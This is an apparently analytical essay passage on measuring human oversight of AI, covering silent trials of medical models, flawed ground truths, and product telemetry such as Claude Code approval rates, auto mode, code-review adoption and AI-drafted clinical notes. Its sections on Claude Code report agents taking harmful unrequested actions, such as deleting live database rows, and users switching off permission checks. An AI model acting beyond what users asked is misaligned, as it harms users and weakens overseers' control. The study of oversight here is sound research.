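In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe three stages of testing at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Developers first build a model on past records, then run it silently, and only then test it in a clinical trial where it can influence care. In the silent stage of their study, the clinical team assessed and treated each child as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the ultrasound images from that visit and logged its prediction, which the clinical team could not see. The researchers later compared the predictions with whether each child had had surgery.

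Tests on past records can miss problems that appear in daily use. Live data may arrive late or incomplete, and a hospital's patients, equipment and standards of care change over time.

Testing after launch has a different drawback, because by then the predictions affect the outcomes. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) call this performative prediction in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. One of their examples is QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. If a doctor sees a high score and prescribes statins, the patient may stay healthy because of the warning, which will then look wrong in the records. This can't happen in a silent trial, because the doctor doesn't see the score.

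### The infant hydronephrosis model

Hydronephrosis is swelling of one or both kidneys caused by urine not draining properly. In some infants it goes away without treatment, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell these cases apart, hospitals usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years, and some children also have invasive tests that are painful and expose them to radiation. The Toronto model estimates from an ultrasound whether a child will need surgery. Its developers hoped it would spare some children these tests and get others to surgery sooner.

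They summarised its accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counted as half. A model that always ranks them correctly has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5.

The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which the developers had set aside for testing. It was 0.50 in the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidney scans from 150 patients. The model flagged every scan at the threshold the team had chosen. Its sensitivity, the share of obstructed kidneys that it flagged, was therefore 100%, and a hospital that monitored only sensitivity would have thought the model was working perfectly. Its specificity, the share of unobstructed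 kidneys that it cleared, was 0%.

Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. The patients in the silent trial were younger than those in the original data (an average age of 35 weeks, compared with 61). A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%). The original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. They tried correcting for each.

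| Correction | AUC in the first silent trial |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Model also given age and side of kidney | 0.51 |
| Images re-saved as JPEG files | 0.84 |
| Both corrections | 0.85 |

The paper lists all three shifts as problems that the team corrected, but the file format accounts for nearly all of the loss. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) comments that reviewing the differences between the two groups before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. That may be true if the review had included the file format. Comparing only the patients would have pointed to age and side, which contributed little to the loss.

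The team then retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, or 0.92 without age and side. This is better evidence than the 0.85, which depended on a correction the researchers had found by trial and error on the first trial's data. But the intervals around these figures are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated repeated scans of the same kidney as independent.

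A high AUC also does not guarantee a useful threshold. In the second trial, the model flagged 97% of the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys and cleared 54% of the 636 scans of unobstructed ones. That is about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones, so four in five flags were wrong. Clinicians overseeing this model would have to reject most of its flags without becoming careless about the rest.

Even without a silent trial, clinicians would probably have noticed if a tool flagged every kidney. A silent trial with enough patients would also detect a smaller drop in performance, say from 0.90 to 0.75, which clinicians might well have missed because each of them sees only some of the patients and learns months later who needed surgery.

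### What a silent trial contributes to measuring oversight

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Clinicians, working as usual, find 80 of them. The hidden AI flags 90, including 75 of the 80 the clinicians found.

| Ill patients | Clinicians find | Clinicians miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| AI misses | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of 100 ill patients, the AI misses 10 and the clinicians, working unaided, miss 20. The 20 patients on whom they disagree matter most for oversight. If the clinicians later see the AI's output and always side with whichever was right, they will find 95 of the ill. If they always side with whichever was wrong, they will find only 75, fewer than the 80 they found on their own. Following the AI every time gives 90.

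This range depends not only on the two error rates but also on how much the AI's errors overlap with the clinicians'. If the AI found 90 of the 100 patients, including all 80 that the clinicians found, perfect oversight would find 90. If the AI and the clinicians had only 70 patients in common, perfect oversight would find all 100. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate tools might therefore prefer the one whose errors overlap less with its clinicians' errors, as long as the clinicians can tell when to believe it.

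A silent trial cannot show whether they can, because nobody responds to the AI's output. It measures the error rate *e* in the first section's formula, but not the catch rate *C* or the false-alarm rate *F*. The evidence from Penda suggests that good responses can't be assumed, since its officers used only about a fifth of the advice that could have made their plans safer. Joshi and colleagues also object that the AUC does not measure whether an AI changes decisions or improves outcomes.

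Even the range from 75 to 95 assumes that clinicians change their minds only when the AI disagrees with them. In the Colorado child protection trial, the score seemed to improve decisions partly by letting social workers focus more on the new allegation. An AI could also make clinicians less careful with every patient, including those it gets wrong and they would have gotten right without it. The unaided error rate from a silent trial would then not be a good guide to how well they would spot the AI's mistakes.

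### When clinicians' diagnoses serve as the ground truth

Filling in the table above requires knowing which 100 patients are ill, but researchers often know only what the clinicians found. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* commonly compared the AI's results with the existing radiology reports because this is relatively simple.

If the clinicians' diagnoses serve as the ground truth, only 80 patients count as ill. The AI flagged 75 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is really 90%. The 15 ill patients that the AI flagged but the clinicians missed count as false positives. The clinicians' own sensitivity appears to be 100% because their diagnoses are treated as correct by definition.

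This method overestimates the AI's sensitivity because the AI does better on the patients whom clinicians also find. It flagged 75 of the 80 patients they found (94%) but only 15 of the 20 they missed (75%). This pattern is probably common, because obvious cases are easy for both. If the AI were better at the cases that clinicians miss, the same method would underestimate its sensitivity.

Checking only the disagreements takes less work than checking everyone, but it does not solve the whole problem. Suppose the AI also flags 45 of the 900 healthy patients and clinicians flag none. The disagreements then include 65 patients to check, 60 flagged only by the AI and 5 only by the clinicians.

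| Ground truth | Patients known to be ill | AI's sensitivity | Clinicians' sensitivity | AI's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' diagnoses | 80 | 94% | 100% | 60 |
| Diagnoses plus a check of all disagreements | 95 | 95% | 84% | 45 |
| A check of every patient | 100 | 90% | 80% | 45 |

Checking the disagreements corrects the count of false positives and shows that the AI finds more patients than the clinicians do. But it makes the estimate of the AI's sensitivity slightly less accurate, because it doesn't find the five patients both missed, who are among the 860 both considered healthy. A random sample of 172 of those 860 would contain one of the five on average, so estimating how many patients both missed would take a lot of work.

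Sometimes the ground truth is missing because nobody ordered the test that would provide it. Joshi and colleagues discuss AI that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Only an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound of the heart, can confirm the diagnosis, and clinicians order it for only some patients. Researchers can check the AI's flags in those patients, but the disease is not equally common in the rest, so the share of correct flags will differ too. The AI could also be most valuable for patients without an echocardiogram, because nobody suspects that they are ill.

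The kidney trial had a milder form of this problem. Its ground truth was whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes. A model with a perfect AUC would have predicted which children had surgery, including any who did not need it.

### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A recent NHS deployment shows how a hospital might reasonably accept incomplete verification, and what it cannot learn as a result. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial AI in shadow mode in seven hospital trusts. The AI can report 124 kinds of abnormality, none of which is labelled "cancer". Each trust must decide in advance which of these should move an X-ray up the radiologists' queue.

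In June and July 2024, the AI silently processed 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested. Two months is too short to learn which of these patients had lung cancer, so the researchers also ran the AI on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. For each set of findings, they could then compare the number of known cancers it would catch with the number of new X-rays it would move up the queue.

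| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Known cancers flagged | New X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen by a group of clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 that the supplier and clinical leads had rated as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A threshold decision like this suits a silent trial well. Going from 32 findings to 41 would catch 18 more of the 1,282 known cancers, but would give priority to almost two in five X-rays, too many for priority to mean much. The clinicians' judgment also mattered, because a statistical link can mislead. For example, arthritis of the spine was more common in the cancer group, but that group was also about 12 years older on average.

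The 95.9% is the AI's sensitivity to cancers that radiologists had already noticed, like the 94% in the example. Bramley and colleagues included a cancer only if the original radiology report had noted an abnormality that needed follow-up. They left out cancers that the radiologist had missed, reasoning that reading those X-rays sooner would not have changed the patient's care. That exclusion is defensible for setting the order of a queue, but it means the figure does not show how often the AI would alert a radiologist to a cancer that he or she was about to miss.

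The researchers did not verify the new X-rays individually either. They assumed that 1% showed a detectable cancer, which gave a specificity of 79% for the 32 findings. The specificity hardly changed when they varied this assumption from 0.5% to 2%. They also estimate that 99.95% of the X-rays without a flag would be free of detectable lung cancer, but at a rate of 1% the figure would be 99% even if the AI flagged X-rays at random. The clinicians chose the 32 findings using the same data that produced these results, so performance elsewhere may be worse.

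### Uneven practice and the work on guidance

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) suggests that weak verification is widespread. The review included 75 of the 891 articles found in a search covering 2015 to 2025. The studies differed in what they called the method and why they used it, and what they reported varied widely. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against a clinical ground truth established on site, and those checks varied in thoroughness.

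The reviewers also found relatively little about the people who would use the tools. Even while the output stays hidden, researchers can ask clinicians what they need and whether the tool would fit into their work. The kidney team in Toronto timed the software at under a minute per prediction, designed its interface with clinicians and patient representatives, and surveyed families. Of 44 respondents, 68% supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace their contact with the doctor.

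Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is an international consortium that is developing guidance on silent trials to make practice more consistent. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. The consortium's members want hospitals to use silent trials to test more than accuracy. A trial can also test whether the AI works equally well for different groups of local patients, which risk threshold to use, whether data stay secure and how the tool fits into the workflow.

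Silent trials still had no formal guidelines in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). In it, Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and co-wrote the scoping review, says she would like silent trials to become mandatory when adopting medical AI. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describe silent evaluation as a useful bridge to clinical use that remains "conceptually unsettled". A mandate would do limited good without a standard for verification, since a hospital could meet it by comparing the AI with the hospital's own radiology reports.

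### Withholding an alert that could help

In the worked example, 15 ill patients went undiagnosed although the AI had correctly flagged each of them. Whether it was wrong to withhold those warnings depends partly on what people knew at the time. The AI also flagged 45 healthy patients, so one in four of the 60 patients flagged only by the AI was ill. In the first kidney trial, acting on the flags would have meant treating every child as a likely candidate for surgery.

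Kwong and colleagues think researchers have an ethical duty to test an AI first where it can do little harm. In a silent trial, patients receive the care they would have had anyway, unaffected by predictions that may be worthless. On this view, showing an untested alert is riskier than withholding it.

That argument weakens as evidence for the AI accumulates. Randomized trials usually rely on equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better for the patient. Chislett and colleagues discuss equipoise for hold-out sets, which are groups of patients whose scores a hospital withholds after a model is in use so that developers can retrain it on outcomes it has not influenced. They argue that equipoise can exist only until somebody has established that the model helps. A silent trial starts with much more uncertainty, but after a year of good results it may be in much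 the same position as a hold-out set.

Chislett and colleagues would base the decision on how soon harm could occur. They consider it defensible to withhold a Scottish model's scores from doctors when the model predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year, because doctors have other information and any harm is likely to be small and slow. For a model that checks for sepsis every 15 minutes, they call withholding alerts a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent. Their example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Kwong and colleagues cite as a widely adopted tool that predicted poorly when outsiders tested it. A duty to show alerts exists only if the alerts are accurate, and this model's accuracy was in doubt. A short silent trial before launch could have settled that question with fewer patients at risk.

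*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) acknowledges that withholding scores "appears ethically tenuous" but defends it because there is often no other way to keep a model accurate for everyone. This defence does not apply to a silent trial once researchers have their answer, because the hospital can end the trial. Researchers could limit unnecessary withholding by deciding in advance how many cases they need and what result would lead them to stop.

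Consent is also contested. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, notes that silent running complicates equipoise and informed consent. Asking patients for consent would respect their choice, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would bias the measured error rates. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* proposes that researchers should at least disclose a trial that may affect clinical decisions, even if they do not need consent. A fully silent trial does not affect decisions, so it arguably falls outside that rule, although a patient might still want to know that an unread warning exists. Formal requirements are often light. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies in the United States typically qualify for expedited ethics review, and the Manchester study needed no formal ethical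 approval because it was a service evaluation.

There is also disagreement over whether researchers should look through the hidden alerts for patients in danger. Older debates about chance discoveries in research offer arguments on both sides. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that if researchers ought to tell participants about a medical finding they stumble on, they sometimes ought to search for such findings too, but it accepts that the cost and the uncertain benefit may rule this out for now. *A Just Standard*, on brain imaging, points out that a data scientist is unlikely to have the expertise to recognise an abnormality, and that leaving the decision to each researcher would produce uneven results. Both problems would arise in a silent trial if only engineers could see the log.

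Much of the conflict disappears if the AI's output is hidden only until the clinician has recorded a decision. A second clinician could then review the cases where the AI disagreed and call back any patient who seems to have been missed. Researchers could still measure unaided decisions, and they would also have the check of disagreements that many silent trials lack. They would have to analyse the patients who were called back separately, because those patients' later outcomes would no longer show what happens without the AI. A review within a few days would probably be soon enough to help a patient with a suspicious chest X-ray, but it would usually be too late for a patient with sepsis.

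## Logs of approvals, edits and overrides

A silent trial measures how often an AI errs, but not how people respond to it. Telemetry, the record of users' actions in a product, captures those responses for every user, over months or years of real work, at almost no cost. But it rarely includes the correct answers, so a company may know exactly how often its users overrule the AI without knowing how often they should.

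### What the rates count

Similar-sounding rates often have different denominators.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of code suggestions | Suggestions the programmer inserts | Suggestions the tool displays |
| Approval of permission prompts | Prompts the user approves | Prompts that appear |
| Full auto-approval | Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | All sessions |
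| Interruption | Turns that the user stops | All turns |
| Draft use | Replies that start from the AI's draft | Replies for which a draft appears |
| Edit rate | AI-written words that the user changes | All AI-written words |
| Adoption | Suggestions that end up in the final code | All suggestions |

Acceptance rates first became popular with code completion, where an assistant suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Programmers accepted roughly 20% to 30% of suggestions. Early research found that those who accepted more also felt more productive, so the rate seemed a convenient measure of a tool's value. It was a poor measure of oversight because a programmer who keeps typing counts as having rejected the suggestion, whether it was wrong, came too late or went unread.

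With agents, an approval can have larger consequences, because the user may be allowing a command that deletes files or sends data elsewhere.

### How Claude Code users change with experience

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless they turned these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

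Anthropic thinks that experienced users now oversee the agent by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. The less favourable reading is that they have replaced a check on every action with an occasional glance.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for monitoring than it seems. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, which does not count as an interruption. Suppose a turn involves five requests and the user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each one. About 14% of turns will include a refusal (1 − 0.97⁵). This user may therefore step in more often than one who approves everything in advance and interrupts 9% of turns.

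Longer turns also leave more time for interruptions. A user who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns does so five times in 100 minutes of the agent's work, while one who interrupts 9% of two-minute turns does so 4.5 times. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

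The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication on 18 February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Almost every user passes through the first 50 sessions, but only the heaviest users reach 750, and they may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Changes in who uses a product can also change its overall averages. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests this may be one reason the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of sessions and experienced users 40%, and each group accounts for half of all sessions. The overall rate is 30%. If new users' share of sessions rises to three-quarters, the overall rate falls to 25%, even though neither group's rate has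 changed.

Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, to decide between the two readings. They would also need a sample of actions that somebody should have stopped. Experienced users with auto-approval are monitoring effectively if they stop as many of these actions as people who approve each step, and do so before any damage. If they mostly interrupt because the agent is slow, while harmful actions go through, then auto-approval has removed a check on the agent.

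### What an approval rate of 97% can mean

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company argues that this high rate suggests many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish it.

If users reject 3% of requests and a share *e* of the requested actions are wrong, users catch at most 3% ÷ *e* of the wrong actions. If 10% of actions are wrong, they catch at most 30% of them. If 1% are wrong, they could catch anywhere from none to all of them. A perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests in that case.

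Trends are just as hard to interpret. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or the model may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. In the hypothetical example below, either change produces about the same rise in the approval rate.

| | At first | The model improves | Users check less |
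|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that are wrong | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Approval rate | 93.4% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Wrong actions approved, per 1,000 | 32 | 8 | 68 |

Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded. These figures are consistent with a better agent that needs less correction, but employees may also have checked its work less.

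An audit could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose users reject 300 of 10,000 requests, and reviewers check all 300 and find that 120 of the actions were wrong. The reviewers also check a random 970 of the 9,700 approved actions and find eight wrong, which implies about 80 among all approvals. Users therefore caught about 120 of 200 wrong actions, or 60%, and wrongly rejected 180 of about 9,800 correct ones, or 1.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 43% to 78%, because the sample contained only eight missed errors.

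Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans, which Claude Code can present to outline its work before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for prompts, and the company takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a plan is easier to understand than a shell command and people see far fewer of them. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the difference in rejection rates is not a direct measure of how much more carefully they check plans.

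Many requests also never reach the user. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

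Such standing permissions change the approval rate in ways that have little to do with how carefully people read. Suppose a user who refuses 30 of 1,000 requests writes a rule that lets 500 harmless commands through. The user still refuses 30 of the remaining 500, so the approval rate drops from 97% to 94%. If the rule also covers those 30 commands, they run without the user's review and the approval rate rises to 100%.

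Product defaults also affect approval counts. Claude Code used to require approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. On 14 August 2026, the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. This change would reduce the number of manual approvals even if users' opinions of the agent stayed the same.

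### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its logs to argue that auto mode is safer than manual approval. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

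Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity which the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

This comparison uses real incidents, which are hard to study in any other way. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may differ in experience, session length and the tasks they gave the agent. For example, cautious developers working on live databases might prefer manual approval, which would give the manual group more opportunities for serious harm.

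Another problem is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. In the hypothetical example below, both modes match Anthropic's figures, but auto mode has more harmful sessions overall because the safety systems flag its sessions three times as often.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

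The ranking reverses if auto-mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged (6.3 ÷ 2.4). If they are equally or less likely to be flagged, auto mode keeps its advantage among the harms that the safety systems detect. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, and neither group includes harmful sessions that the systems missed.

The grading may also have favoured one mode. A model judged from the record whether the user had wanted an action, and it could have made different mistakes in the two modes. In a manual session, it might have mistaken an approval for a request. That would hide some harm in the manual group, and the true gap would be larger than the reported one. Errors in the other direction are also possible, and the announcement does not compare the model's grades with human ones.

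The label "manual approval" may not mean that a person approved every command. Manual mode obeys standing permissions that are broad enough to run any code, while auto mode ignores them. Some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. If so, the comparison would partly reflect the danger of standing permissions rather than poor human judgment.

Anthropic published these figures in an announcement promoting auto mode, and it chose which comparison to present. The figures are weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm than manual approval as people practise it, and they provide little evidence about careful review. Anthropic's separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the self-selection by planting a dangerous command in each tester's session. Anthropic's earlier post reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone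 beyond what employees wanted. The company advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Those 52 actions cannot be used to calculate a human catch rate either, because they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had noticed it later. Anthropic could not include errors that nobody had found, and the hospitals that treat their clinicians' diagnoses as the ground truth have the same problem.

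### Why people leave AI suggestions unused

Outsiders can use public code repositories to trace what happens after an AI gives advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. In some, a human or AI reviewer proposed specific replacement code. The researchers counted a proposal as adopted if a later change altered the same line, the new code was more similar to the proposal than to the original, and the project kept the change.

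Programmers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and the humans 25,673, so programmers adopted a similar number from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from humans.

Human and AI reviewers also comment on different things and have different authority. A maintainer can refuse to merge code until its author makes a change, which gives the author a reason to comply even if unpersuaded.

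Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that programmers had discussed but not adopted, and found that only 28.7% were incorrect. In 24.0% of cases, someone fixed the problem another way, and in 11.2% someone claimed to have fixed it but the researchers found no matching change. A suggestion would count as a failure under an adoption rate even if it had alerted the programmer to a real defect.

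The 28.7% applies only to unused suggestions that had received a reply. More than 85% of the reviews started by an AI ended without a reply. Some programmers may have dismissed the advice as obviously wrong, while others may never have read it.

### Code survival as a measure of correction

Faulty code that a reviewer approves may need fixing later, so researchers have measured survival, the time a line stays unchanged after it enters a project. If people soon rewrite a line, the reviewer might have been wrong to approve it.

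Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much this measure depends on the researcher's choices. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects and ran 88 versions of the analysis. The versions differed in how they tracked a line, what counted as a change, whether large pull requests counted for more than small ones, and whether they compared code across projects or only within each project.

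For agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, the direction of the difference from human code was fairly consistent. The agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions of the analysis, showed no detectable difference in 19, and was changed sooner in one. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks with less supervision, the result depended on a statistical choice. The table shows the 22 versions that compared Devin's code with human code across projects.

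| How the analysis calculates uncertainty | Devin's code lasts longer | No detectable difference | Devin's code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every line as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Groups lines by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Groups lines by project | 1 | 18 | 3 |

One decision to restructure a project can change thousands of lines at once, and counting each line as separate evidence makes the result look much more certain than it is. Grouping the lines by project avoids this and is the more credible choice here. None of the 22 versions of the analysis that used this grouping and compared code within the same projects found a difference for Devin. But only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so a difference smaller than roughly threefold could have gone undetected.

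The length of follow-up also affected the results. Rahman and colleagues used a hazard ratio to compare how likely AI-written and human-written lines were to change at any given moment. A ratio above 1 means that the AI's lines change sooner. Keeping only code that could be followed for at least eight months excluded 61.7% of Devin's lines and raised one estimate of its ratio from 0.90 to 1.70, mainly because a different set of pull requests remained.

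Even a perfect survival analysis would be a weak measure of correction, because code changes for many reasons. After adjusting for classification errors, the researchers estimated that about a quarter of modifications fixed defects, for both AI-written and human-written code. The rest added features, tidied the code or adapted it to something new. Some of Devin's code also changed early because the work was unfinished. Of 20 sampled modifications that Devin made to its own code, 14 were part of the original piece of work.

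Counting only changes that fix defects helps if researchers can identify those changes. One change labelled "fix" only restyled 128 of Devin's lines. A keyword rule counted it as a defect repair, but two of three language models did not. Measuring survival can also miss defects, because lines with unnoticed defects stay unchanged.

### How often clinicians use AI-drafted messages

Many clinicians now see an AI-drafted reply when they answer a patient's message, and can start from the draft or write their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* identified 35 studies of such drafts and found that, in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

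The most detailed usage logs come from a health system in New York. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, followed 75 professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals started from the AI-drafted reply in 19.4% of the cases where one appeared. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the model. The drafts had also become better, but a manager who saw only the logs might have thought that clinicians were becoming less critical.

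The rate depends heavily on the denominator. The system wrote drafts for all messages, including the 80% that received no reply. If every reply came with a draft, clinicians used only about 4% of all drafts (19.4% of 20%).

Two other pilots show how one set of logs can produce different rates. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that clinicians at Stanford used drafts 20% of the time on average. That average gives a clinician who answered ten messages the same weight as one who answered 200. Across all replies that had a draft available, the rate was 14.5% (an average of 8.6 drafts used for every 59.4 replies). *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital chose the draft for 529 of 919 replies, but only 227 of the replies they sent contained more than 10% of the draft's text.

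| Pilot | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Replies started from a draft, where one appeared | 19.4% |
| Stanford | Average of each clinician's rate of use | 20% |
| Stanford | All used drafts, out of all replies with a draft | 14.5% |
| Dutch hospital | Replies started from a draft | 58% |
| Dutch hospital | Replies that kept more than 10% of the draft | 25% |

The Dutch clinicians may have opened many drafts to see whether they were any good, then rewritten them. If so, counting clicks on the draft button would overstate their reliance on the AI.

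These rates don't measure whether clinicians kept the right drafts. To find out, researchers would have to count the errors in both the used and the discarded drafts, which is slow by hand. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford. The better of two versions found at least one error in 307 drafts, about 20%.

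The model's error labels were too unreliable to serve as the ground truth. In a subset of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57 and the model in 36, and their labels matched exactly for only 50. Even with a reliable count, fewer errors in the used drafts would not prove that clinicians had spotted the bad drafts, because complicated questions might both lead to worse drafts and make clinicians prefer to write their own answers.

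### What clinicians change in visit notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The clinician is supposed to check the draft before signing it, and researchers can see every change by comparing the draft with the signed note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The supplier's software reported these figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes, and those 960 may not have been typical.

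This variation probably reflects personal style as well as vigilance. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited. Four left their drafts essentially unchanged, while 28 made very large changes, apparently restructuring whole notes. The pattern did not differ significantly between specialty groups. A clinician who rewrites every note in a preferred format will have a high edit rate without necessarily catching more errors.

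Edits often add information that the AI never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits that used a commercial scribe made by Abridge, their employer. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's input did not support. The clinician might have added a recent laboratory result or something the patient said while the scribe was not recording. Such an edit improves the note but does not correct a mistake in the AI's summary of the recording.

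Clinicians in one emergency department mostly added text. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* counted 18,140 added words and 2,274 deleted words across 248 notes, a ratio of about eight to one.

Reading the edits is more informative than counting words. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Tests and other orders appeared in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of terminology and style were less common, which suggests that clinicians mostly edit the medical content.

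But a change to medical content is not always a correction. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg", which corrected an obvious mistake. Changing "due to" to "likely due to", however, might correct an overconfident statement or protect the clinician from legal liability. The same group interviewed 30 clinicians about their edits for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Of these, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned legal, billing and evidence requirements, and 26 mentioned making notes more professional and easier to review.

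More editing also does not guarantee a better result. In simulated consultations described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. Although this is a laboratory result, it shows why an edit count needs a separate measure of quality.

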